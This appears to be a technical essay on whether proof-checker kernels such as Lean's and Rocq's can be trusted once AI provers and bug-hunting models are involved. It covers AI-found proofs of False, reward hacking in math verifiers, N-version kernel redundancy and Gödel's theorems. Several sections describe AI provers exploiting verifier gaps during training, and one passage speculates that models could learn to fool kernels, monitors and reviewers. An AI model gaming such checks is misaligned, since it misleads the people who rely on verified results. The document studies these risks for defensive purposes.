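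Kernel exploits would also be harder to notice. DeepSeek's exploit became public because the company printed two proofs short enough for readers to see the gap. DeepSeek did not release its other PutnamBench solutions at the time, and Xin said the team rarely discusses its work with outsiders. A proof that exploited a kernel bug could pass both the axiom check and SafeVerify, and it might be thousands of lines long. A laboratory that accepted such a proof during training might never find out.

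Researchers have since used AI models to search for kernel bugs. The models found some, but this doesn't show how often a prover would come across one while trying to solve ordinary problems.

### Designing the reward

The simplest countermeasure is to forbid the feature that a model exploited. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search, attributes the two faulty PutnamBench proofs to `apply?` and bans the tactic by default. The ban has little downside, since it rules out only the occasional proof that `apply?` completes properly, but it would not prevent a different exploit.

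LongCat's developers use a broader filter. It parses the problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and checks that the two are consistent. It can therefore detect altered problems without a list of every possible alteration. But it examines the code before Lean has worked out what each symbol means, whereas comparator checks the statement afterward.

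*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using a patched version of Lean, checking the axioms and including the strictest available verification in the reward. GasStationManager gave similar advice in Rute's thread. He accepted that strict checks would slow training, but thought this better than discovering a flaw after using a lot of computing time. Auditing the final proofs can correct a benchmark score, but it leaves the exploit in the model, as the 2026 tests of DeepSeek's prover showed.

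Updating Lean can also take a lot of work. When a forum member ran DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because the names of library theorems had changed. A laboratory that updates during a project may therefore have to repair its training data and retrain a model that has learned the old names. DeepSeek was still using a version of Lean from the previous summer, and had excluded nine PutnamBench problems that did not work with it.

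Outside formal proof, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared ways of checking answers to mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. One verifier was a small language model trained to judge answers. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards began to diverge sharply from the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-4o, on samples of 1,000 questions. The model in training had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. A rule-based verifier remained stable, as did a language model verifier without the special training.

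Arunkumar and colleagues measured the damage more directly. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on verifiers that accepted too much, and scored every attempt with an exact verifier that didn't affect the training. As a control, they trained a model on the exact verifier's rewards. With one of the faulty verifiers, the model ended with a lower true score than the control in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The model exploited a second faulty verifier, built differently, even more heavily.

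The same experimental design could be used in Lean, although the size of these effects cannot be carried over. A laboratory could train one prover on a fast check and another on comparator, and have comparator score every attempt by both. A growing gap between the first prover's reward and its comparator score would show when an exploit had started to spread. The difference between the two provers' final comparator scores would show how much the exploit had lowered the first prover's score.

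## How readily does AI find proofs of False when told to look?

AI models are well suited to looking for proofs of False. A model can read a kernel's source code, guess where a check is missing, and write a file that exploits the gap. The kernel then accepts or rejects the file, usually within seconds. An accepted proof of False that uses no extra axioms always indicates a serious fault, so nobody has to judge whether a success is real. In 2026, people who gave models this task found bugs much faster than the earlier record suggested.

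### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin reported an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for proofs of False for about 72 hours, with hints from experts, and found seven in Rocq. By his account, people had found about one of the bugs on the Rocq developers' public list of critical bugs each year. *Coq Coq Correct!*, by Sozeau and colleagues, gives the same rate.

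That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the yearly figure counts bugs found when few people were deliberately attacking the kernel. A group of experts who spent three days on nothing else might also have found several. But the experiment does show that the public list was far from complete.

The model found two proofs of False in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean, and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin warned that Rocq had received better hints, so the scores are not a fair ranking of the systems. A score of zero is also weak evidence of soundness on its own. If finds are independent and a search like this finds one bug on average, it will still find none 37% of the time. If it finds three on average, it will find none about 5% of the time. So even after the March result, Lean's official kernel could have contained several bugs that a similar search could have found.

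### A leftover variable

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug involved opaque declarations, whose contents the kernel checks once and never unfolds afterwards. Lean fixed it on 22 July in version 4.32.1.

To check a function, the kernel introduces a temporary variable for the input, much as a mathematician writes "let x be any number". In a proof, the variable may stand for an assumption, like the h in `swap`. No temporary variable should remain in a finished declaration, because the declaration could then rely on an unproved assumption. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque declarations.

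Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Lean's developers pointed out that such a program could already use cruder methods, such as Limperg's direct edit of the environment, so they did not regard the bug as a new way to attack users.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

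Kumar had produced the project with AI assistance, according to de Moura's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture could conceivably be right, so the reduction to False made the fault much easier to recognise. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

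The check was missing from the code that makes private copies of nested types, such as `TreeList` in the earlier example. Suppose the outer type is a list with a label instead of a plain list, and none of its constructors mentions the label. De Moura calls such a parameter "phantom". The label disappears from the private copy, and because the kernel checked only the copy, it never checked the expression the user supplied as the label.

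This breaks soundness because the rest of the kernel relies on everything in an accepted declaration having the right type. An unchecked expression could treat an item of one type as if it belonged to another. Statements are types in Lean, so if the kernel mixes up two types, it can accept a proof of something trivial as a proof of False. Lean's rules forbid the faulty label, so de Moura describes the problem as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory.

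An ordinary definition could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the label and reports the error. Triggering it required a metaprogram that sent the declaration straight to the kernel. Unlike the code needed for Hulin's bug, the metaprogram did not have to run alongside the kernel that did the final check, so comparator gave no protection.

A slightly outdated version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug, also accepted the project. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available. De Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

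### Eight routes to False in a month

More fixes followed within two weeks. Lean listed twelve kernel changes for version 4.33.0 on 10 August. Five repaired known soundness problems, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and one repaired a possible soundness problem. Two addressed issues not known to affect soundness, and four made the kernel more robust. Version 4.33.1 closed three more routes to False on 21 August. Lean's developers thus fixed eight soundness problems in 30 days, not counting the errors in the GMP arithmetic library.

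| What was missing | Fixed in | Does the flaw survive export to a text file? |
|---|---|---|
| A check for leftover variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1 | No |
| A type check on parameters that no constructor uses | 4.32.2 | Yes |
| A ban on names that clash with the kernel's private copies | 4.33.0 | No |
| A safeguard in the module system | 4.33.0 | No |
| Recognition of every universe level that may be the level of statements | 4.33.0 | Yes |
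| A fixed answer to the question whether two expressions are equal | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| An error when the kernel cannot tell whether a type is a statement | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| Protection against overflow when counting references to an object | 4.33.1 | Probably |

The last column is the one that matters to comparator users. Lean's developers gave the answers for the first five rows. The answers for the equality and statement bugs follow from tests of the exploits on nanoda, which reads only exported files. The answer for the reference-counting bug, the memory fault described earlier, is less clear, but the developers considered the bug relevant to anyone checking proofs from an untrusted source.

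Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three bugs in the last rows, using the company's internal models. According to Lean, an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits from the reported equality bug. Turning a known weakness into a working proof of False used to take an expert, which gave users some protection between the report and the repair. If an agent can do this step, a public bug report also helps anyone who wants to attack an older version. Provers often run on older versions, as DeepSeek's did in 2025.

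### Where proofs end and data begins

Two of the eight bugs involved the kernel's restrictions on extracting information from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of a statement as equal, so the kernel must stop users from extracting certain information. One proof that "some whole number is less than 10" might use 3 as its example, and another might use 7. If a user could extract the example, the two equal proofs would have to yield equal numbers, and 3 = 7 would follow.

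The kernel must therefore determine whether a type is a statement or ordinary data. Statements belong to the lowest universe level, but a level can also be an expression containing variables, which may or may not simplify to the lowest one. Because of a bug fixed in version 4.33.0, the kernel missed some expressions that could simplify to that level.

The bug fixed in version 4.33.1 was in a function that checks whether something is a statement. The function computed a type, simplified it, and checked whether the result was the lowest level. If the simplification got stuck, the function returned "no" when it should have rejected the input. The kernel then skipped the guard and allowed data to be extracted from a proof. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, but Lean's developers believed that Lean4Lean did not have the bug. The first fix was incomplete because another file contained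 a copy of the faulty test.

### A question with two answers

The equality bug was subtler, because the kernel could reach False without confirming any equality that Lean's rules forbid. No algorithm can confirm every equality that the rules allow, as Carneiro has argued, so the kernel may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. Once it had confirmed the first two equalities, all three expressions were in one group, so it would accept that a equals c when it would otherwise have rejected it.

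Either answer is harmless by itself, since "no" only means that the kernel has not found a reason to say "yes", but some code relied on getting the same answer each time. A crafted input exploited the change in answer to make the kernel generate a recursor (the rule for defining functions on a type) whose type did not match the way it computed, which made it possible to derive False. The fix stores an answer only for the exact pair of expressions that the kernel compared, so earlier comparisons can no longer change the answer.

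Version 4.33.1 also added the check on generated recursors that Adjedj had described as missing nearly two years earlier. The check compares the type of a recursor's result with the type the recursor is supposed to return. Confirming only that the result has some type would miss errors. For example, if a recursor is supposed to return a number but omits one of the inputs to the final calculation, it returns a well-typed function of that input instead of a number.

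Other changes narrowed what an attacker could make the kernel do. By default, it now refuses to compute a whole number that takes up more than 128 MB, which still allows numbers of about 300 million digits. This limit prevents a short proof from requiring enormous calculations and keeps the arithmetic library within the range where it has been used heavily. Such changes are relatively safe because a check that can only reject inputs cannot make the kernel accept a new false theorem.

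### After August

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated 14 September, describes three soundness bugs found through adversarial testing with AI. Selsam had already reported these three bugs and version 4.33.1 had fixed them, so they do not add to the count of eight. The release's other kernel changes were extra checks.

Another apparent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared the same month. Security researchers testing a new code-review method with GPT-5.6 found that Lean's compiled code and its logical definitions disagreed about an operation that extracts part of a string. If the starting position is far beyond the end of the string, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a user could combine the two results to prove that an empty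 string equals a non-empty one, and from that prove anything.

The proof relied on the faster variant of `decide`, not on a kernel bug, so Lean's command for printing axioms showed the additional axiom. Someone who looked only at the blue check marks would have been fooled. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after the report.

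In November, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The earlier calculation treats proofs like this as the most suspect, because they settle a famous problem and are far too long for anyone to read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), based partly on its acceptance by the official kernel and several other checkers.

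Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Claude Code to run many of the checks. His log, published as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), records that all 175,187 modules compiled in Lean 4.33.1, which contained the fixes for Selsam's bugs. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. That version still had the disagreement over strings, but the proof could not have relied on it, because exploiting it would have added a fourth axiom.

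### Are the kernels running out of bugs?

The events of 2026 fit two explanations. Lean's kernel may have had a limited number of flaws, most of which AI models found in a single summer, so that little is left to exploit after the repairs. Or each new generation of models may find flaws that the previous one could not.

Several facts favour the hopeful account. The official kernel is a fairly small program, and developers repaired each reported bug quickly. They also added checks that should stop whole families of exploits. The recursor check, for example, would catch a mismatch between a recursor's type and its computation, whatever its cause. The notes for version 4.34.0 list no new way to prove False in the kernel, even though people were looking hard by then.

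The order in which the bugs appeared is less comforting, because it looks like a progression towards deeper bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in the official kernel in March, but people using newer models found several bugs in July and August. Hulin's and Kumar's bugs were simple omissions in how a declaration was checked. Finding the equality bug meant noticing that a harmless-looking shortcut could change the answer to a later question, and exploiting the reference-counting bug meant finding a way to turn a memory fault into a false theorem. But there are too few cases to be sure of the trend, and the failure to recognise statements was another fairly simple omission.

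The faults found over the summer also contradicted half of the reassuring pattern that de Moura described in March, when he said that every known soundness bug was in the kernel's extension layers. Faults in how Lean compares expressions and recognises statements are hard to count as extension faults, because both operations are central to how Lean checks anything.

Hints, running time and the number of people searching may have changed between March and August, as the models did, and any of these changes could explain the difference. Stérin stated how long his search took, but Lean's release notes list only the bugs found. They omit the hours spent and the searches that found nothing, so nobody can work out a discovery rate from them.

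### What a falling rate would mean

Suppose a kernel has 16 flaws. A certain model needs about one day of searching, on average, to find any given one of the eight easy flaws, and about 1,000 days for any given one of the eight hard flaws. Developers repair everything it finds. After two months, they switch to a model that searches 100 times as effectively. If each search has a constant chance of success per day, the expected results are:

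| Month | Model | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| 2 | First | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Second | 7.2 | 0.4 |

By the end of the second month, the discovery rate has fallen by 97%, but nearly half of the original flaws remain. The fall is evidence that the first model has little left to find, but it doesn't show how much the second model would find, because the first model found very few of the hard flaws. The figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever some flaws are much harder to find than others.

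The rate can also fall because people lose interest, or rise because developers add new code. Lean 4.33.0 contained 53 new features and Lean 4.34.0 contained 55. Most of these were outside the kernel, but some other changes in these releases altered it, and any change that does more than make the kernel reject more inputs may introduce a flaw. Lean's developers could leave the kernel almost unchanged, as HOL Light's developers largely have, but users would then miss some improvements in speed and convenience.

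Overlap between separate searches would be better evidence of how many flaws remain than the rate. Suppose two groups independently search the same version of a kernel and each finds five flaws. If four of the flaws are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 5 × 5 / 4, or about six, so few remain. If only one is the same, the estimate is 25. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. For bugs, the estimate tends to be too low because both groups will find the easy ones.

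There is at least one possible case of overlap, a bug in nanoda that Chen reported and Kumar's AI-assisted project also exploited. But Kumar could not rule out that his model had learned of the bug from Chen's report, in which case the overlap would not be evidence of how many bugs were left. A proper comparison would need models with no access to recent bug reports, which is difficult to arrange for a project developed in public.

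Even a complete record of directed searches would not give b, the probability that an ordinary attempt at a proof hits a flaw. Selsam's bugs all needed deliberately constructed input, and a prover that writes normal mathematics might never produce anything similar. But the directed searches show that such inputs exist and that current models can find them, so a prover would be worth worrying about if its reward led it to look for them. A clean record also proves little. Paulson wrote in Machine Logic that, for all he knew, someone would find a monstrous new bug in a proof assistant the next day.

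Continued searching is useful no matter when the bugs run out, because every repair can be applied to old proofs as well as new ones. If someone finds another kernel bug next year, anyone can recheck the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the corrected kernel. Sutherland recorded that nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the full export, so a repeat would take little time. If people keep the exported proofs and rerun them after each fix, a false theorem can survive only until the flaw behind it is found and fixed.

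## Do independent checkers and later readers stop a false proof?

The Riemann hypothesis proof passed the official Lean kernel and several other checkers. Each extra checker adds confidence only if it would probably reject a false proof that the earlier ones accepted. It probably would if the error were accidental, because the error would have to match a flaw in every kernel by chance. Rejection is less likely if an AI system can study the kernels and search for a file that exploits a flaw in each.

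### One file, two bugs

The earlier estimate that two kernels would both accept the same invalid proof once in 100 trillion submissions assumed random, independent failures, so it does not apply to a search that targets known weaknesses. The risk then depends on whether each kernel has a flaw that the search can reach. If each kernel has a 50% chance of having such a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all of them have one is 25% for two kernels and 0.8% for seven.

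Having a flaw in each kernel may not be enough for an attacker, because every kernel has to accept every declaration in the file. If one kernel wrongly accepts only declaration A and another wrongly accepts only declaration B, each will reject a file that contains A and B. The attacker needs flaws that can be exploited with the same declarations, and if only half of all pairs of flaws can be, the 25% falls to 12.5%.

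Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture combined flaws in Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an external checker. The official kernel left part of a declaration unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, so an attacker could fill the part with something that nanoda wrongly accepted. The Lean Language Reference attributes the combination to the nature of the official kernel's bug, which could be paired with other bugs in an external checker. A bug that makes a kernel miscalculate in one special case would probably be harder to pair with a bug in another checker.

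Only an outdated version of nanoda accepted the file, so Lean's developers advised anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. The chance that a kernel has a reachable flaw depends on which version people run. Someone who updates only one of the two kernels leaves a published bug in the other for an attacker to use.

So far the kernels' flaws have been independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the kernels have the same reachable flaw, because their authors copied the same code or misunderstood the same rule. Each kernel still has a reachable flaw 50% of the time overall, so when there is no shared flaw, each has one of its own about 44% of the time. The chance that all k kernels have a flaw is then:

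```
0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444^k
```

| Number of kernels | All have a flaw, if independent | All have a flaw, with a 10% chance of a shared one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10.0% |

The shared flaw hardly matters with two kernels, but with seven it makes the risk about 13 times as high, and no number of kernels can reduce the risk below 10%. It also makes the attack easier, since one exploit works on every kernel and the attacker doesn't have to combine several. Copies of a kernel add no protection. If three of the seven kernels are identical, there are effectively only five, and the risk rises from 0.8% to 3.1% even without any other shared flaw.

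### Flaws that stayed put and flaws that can spread

The equality bug that Lean fixed in August is good evidence for separate kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False based on it and lists the affected kernels as official versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0, and a test build from 1 August. Kernels that independently construct recursors reject the file, most of them with an error about the type being defined appearing in a forbidden place. Two less established kernels, rpylean and nyaya, also accepted it in one set of results, though the test's notes give no cause. By late November, rpylean rejected it.

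The exploit depended on numerical coincidences involving the labels that the official kernel gave to temporary variables. A kernel that tracks variables differently, as nanoda does, is unlikely to reproduce those coincidences. Even the affected kernels rejected the declarations once the coincidences no longer held.

A second file in the arena exploits the same bug in another way. It gets the official kernel to treat a type as a statement in one place and not in another, then extracts data from a proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* explains that other kernels stop this file at one of two points. Some refuse the definition of the type. Others miss the problem in the definition but refuse to extract the data.

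Flaws spread more easily between kernels with a common ancestor. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental fork of nanoda. Its test notes record two false proofs that nanoda accepted until Bailey's project fixed it. One exploited the comparison of recursor rules with themselves, as described earlier. The other exploited a mistake that could make a checker overlook an added "plus one" when comparing universe levels and treat a higher level as no higher than a lower one. A fork made before such a repair keeps the flaw until someone copies the repair. Sonanoda also adds a shortcut that skips some comparisons between the types of proofs, so it could have flaws that nanoda lacks.

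Kernels that share no code can still share flaws if they are modeled on the same kernel. The arena has a test for an old memory error in the official kernel, which occurred when a constant had the wrong number of universe levels. The test is also meant for other kernels that closely follow the official kernel's logic, since they might mishandle the same case.

AI systems have made new kernels easier to write. An AI agent, Claude Code, wrote the arena's vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two invalid proofs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed interest in writing many versions of a program now that language models have reduced the cost. But if one model writes ten kernels, they may all contain the same mistake about Lean's rules, especially if the model learned those rules from the official kernel's source code.

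### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, means having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. Early calculations of its benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities.

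Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification, and their programs had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs for each case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases.

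If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations more and far too many to be due to chance. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

In their counts, when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same case about 1.8% of the time, 36 times the rate of about 0.05% expected if failures were independent. Even so, a second program would have missed few of the first one's failures. The 1.8% is close to the 1% used earlier to show how overlap between two kernels raises the risk, although radar programs and proof checkers may have quite different rates.

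In one of the shared mistakes, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. In another, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees at the vertex. Working separately did not prevent these mistakes because the difficulty was in the problem itself. Several kernel authors who had never read each other's code could likewise misunderstand the same subtle rule about inductive types.

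### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. He and his former students argued that the programs were too small and inadequately tested, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

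In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that what mattered was whether programs failed on the same inputs, which could happen even when their faults were different. The six-language experiment had not tested this. They also pointed out that that experiment's programmers worked from a specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then tested 20 programs from four universities, and in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* it also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

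After acceptance, the six-language team found 11 more faults, two of them identical, so the share of faults that were identical to another rose from about 2% before acceptance to 18% after it. The numbers are small, but they fit a suggestion in the 1986 paper that testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If that holds for Lean, kernels that have passed all the arena's tests will have fewer flaws, but may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

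A checker can only accept or reject, so two kernels that wrongly accept a proof always agree. Another objection to the experiment therefore does not apply to proof checkers. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that it counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, which a voting system might notice.

Knight and Leveson's figures show that extra versions still helped. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Requiring every kernel to accept a proof is stricter than a majority vote, because one correct kernel can stop a false proof even if all the others fail.

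Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs with very low failure rates fail independently, and that informal arguments for this assumption are too weak.

The arena's results allow a rough comparison, though at much higher failure rates. In late November, nine entries in Lean Kernel Arena wrongly accepted at least one of its 97 invalid proofs. The other 27, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none. The nine entries came from seven projects, grouping variants of the same program by name. Using Knight and Leveson's method, we would expect more than one project to accept about two of the 97 proofs if the projects' mistakes were independent. Seven proofs were accepted by more than one project, including one that four projects accepted. People add proofs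 to the arena to test for particular mistakes, so they are not a random sample, and this excess of shared mistakes may not carry over to other proofs.

### When readers see through a proof

A false proof that passes every kernel can still make readers suspicious. Kumar's Collatz project was out for three days before anyone reported the bug behind it. Readers may have noticed a problem sooner, because the project's metaprogram sent a strange declaration straight to the kernel. Most people would also be suspicious of a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture, though a false proof that the conjecture was true would have looked less surprising.

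The supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a string function was even easier to dismiss. Trail of Bits notes that it makes no sense as mathematics and is far shorter than a very large proof by Claude. The same trick would be much harder to spot if it were spread across thousands of files, although the list of axioms would still reveal it.

Mathematicians may also stop reading AI-written arguments once a formal version is available. In July 2026, a mathematician quoted in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* received a 12-page counterexample found by an AI model. He replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later, he heard that another model had formalised it.

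He had some reason to distrust his own reading, because he had earlier missed an error in another AI-written document. An AI model then exposed that error by proving that the argument was wrong. Asking for a formal proof avoids this kind of oversight, but it also removes a reader who might have noticed a proof that exploited the kernel.

### A bet on how long a false proof could last

In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether such a proof would fool the Lean community. One has worked in formal methods and computer security for about eight years and expects it to happen. The other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms and expects it not to. The loser will give the money to a charity of the winner's choice. The first specialist wins if all of the following happen within a year:

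1. Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims to settle a significant question.
2. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it on the community's forum.
3. It passes comparator.
4. It turns out to be flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a subtle weakness in Lean.
5. People take at least 48 hours to discover the flaw.

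The security specialist argues that Lean is attractive for reinforcement learning because it can check answers automatically, but that reinforcement learning has often produced models that cheat. He suspects this may already have happened in Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the bugs it reported by looking for them or came across some while a model was trying to earn rewards. He also thinks nobody can guarantee a system's security. For example, attackers have changed data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells. This exploits a weakness in the hardware, which inspecting the software would not reveal.

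He argues that a model that learned to defeat both the kernel and the systems that monitor it could probably deceive many people as well. He concedes that anyone who reviewed Kumar's Collatz project, even Claude, could tell that it cheated. But he predicts that within the year models will become better at hiding such tricks.

The metaprogrammer agrees that people will find more soundness bugs and that AI models will try to exploit them, but expects the community to catch them in time. Comparator works from an exported text file, so an attacker's code cannot interfere when people examine that file in a fresh copy of Lean. They can then inspect each declaration in many ways, and an exploit built to fool the kernel may look wrong when inspected another way.

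Reviewers can detect a problem with the Collatz declaration in at least two ways. The elaborator rejects it when it is written as ordinary Lean source, and an error appears if someone displays it in the editor and tries to interact with it. Code that tampers with Lean's normal behaviour also has to call unusual functions, which reviewers can often find with a text search.

The second specialist's case is strongest for small exploits that misuse metaprograms. The specialist admits that it is weaker for proofs of a subtly wrong statement. Such a proof may contain nothing irregular for an inspection to find, but it would still count under the bet's terms. The affirmative side could therefore win without anyone finding a bug in Lean.

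The bet also cannot measure the worst outcome, a false proof that fools everybody for the whole year. The optimist would win in that case, because nobody would have discovered the flaw. The bet tests whether people discover flaws within two days, which is a useful measure of how well they respond but gives little evidence of how many flaws they miss.

The bet runs until September 2027. Kumar published the Collatz project before the bet began, so it cannot settle the bet. The Riemann hypothesis proof would matter only if someone found a flaw in it and it met the bet's other conditions.

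### Proofs too long to read

Readers are least able to catch errors in the proofs that most need a second check. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI formulated in Lean its whole solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 1,000 lines an hour would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

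Nobody needs to read the proof itself if the kernel is sound. But anyone guarding against a kernel bug has to look through the whole proof, because the exploit could be in any declaration. The metaprogrammer also worries about length, noting that models can easily produce 100 million lines.

A program can do some of the searching by converting every exported declaration back into Lean source, running the elaborator on it and reporting the failures. This would catch the trick in the Collatz project. Some harmless declarations may also fail, because Lean's printed text can omit details that the elaborator needs, so a person or an AI model would have to sort through the failures. Developers would also have to keep some of these inspections out of training, or a prover could learn to pass both the inspections and the kernel's checks.

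When kernels disagree, the rejection can also give reviewers a particular place to look, but they have to expect false alarms. The arena includes a 1.5 GB export, navier-stokes-euler, which is treated as valid. In late November, 27 entries accepted it, eight declined it or ran out of time, and Lean4Lean rejected it. Lean4Lean also rejected six of the arena's other valid files. Reviewers who get used to dismissing such rejections could dismiss a correct one.

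## What consistency proofs and incompleteness theorems allow

Neither extra kernels nor a proof that one kernel follows the rules of Lean's logic can protect users from a contradiction in those rules. Users would need a proof that the rules themselves are consistent, and a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limits which formal systems can provide one.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

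The theorem concerns any formal system F that meets four conditions:

1. A program can decide whether a statement is an axiom of F and whether a step follows F's rules.
2. F contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, once someone has coded them as numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the usual proofs of the theorem need at least primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory of step-by-step calculation. F may also contain this arithmetic in translation, as set theory does.
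3. F has a formula Prov(A), meaning "F proves A", that behaves as provability should.
4. F is consistent.

Let Con(F) be the statement "not Prov(False)". The theorem is that F does not prove Con(F).

The third condition has a standard precise form:

```
(a) If F proves A, then F proves Prov(A).
(b) F proves: if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)).
(c) F proves: if Prov(A implies B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B).
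```

Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for which F proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". The rest of the argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose F proves G. By (a), F also proves Prov(G). But F proves that G implies "not Prov(G)", so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G.
2. Step 1 is elementary reasoning about proofs, and (a), (b) and (c) allow F to reproduce it. F therefore proves "Con(F) implies not Prov(G)".
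3. Since "not Prov(G)" is equivalent to G, F proves "Con(F) implies G".
4. If F proved Con(F), it would also prove G, which step 1 rules out.

The condition on Prov matters in practice. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser introduced a formula that counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code number. In a consistent system, this formula picks out the same theorems as the usual one. Yet F can prove that False is not provable in Rosser's sense. F has a proof of not-False with some code number k, so only a proof of False numbered below k would count, and F can prove, one number at a time, that none of those numbers codes a proof of False. Anyone who receives a machine-checked "consistency proof" therefore has to read its definition of provability and ask Pollack's informal question about it.

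### Following the rules and having consistent rules

Gödel's theorem does not prevent a logic from proving that its own checker is correct in this sense:

```
if check(s, p) returns true, then the rules allow a derivation of s
```

This claim is about a program and strings of symbols, and weak arithmetic can express it. Whether any derivation ends in False is a separate question.

MetaRocq's developers had to assume that the computations inside a Rocq proof always end. *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq* (Tan and Forster, 2025) explains why this assumption implies that Rocq is consistent. If someone had a proof of False, its computation would end in a final form, which would still be a proof of False because computation preserves types. That final form would have to begin with one of False's constructors, but False has none. Because the assumption implies consistency, a consistent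 Rocq cannot prove the assumption.

Tan and Forster suggest a partial workaround. Gödel's theorem applies to Rocq as a whole, so Rocq might still be able to prove, for a version of itself with a limited number of universe levels, that computations end. Any proof uses only finitely many levels, so it belongs to some such version. But no single proof inside Rocq could cover all the versions, and Tan and Forster describe even the restricted result as a long-term goal.

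### Why a system's own assurance is worth nothing

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that meets the theorem's other conditions cannot prove its own consistency. If a system F meets those conditions, a proof of Con(F) inside F does not provide reassurance, because it shows that F is inconsistent.

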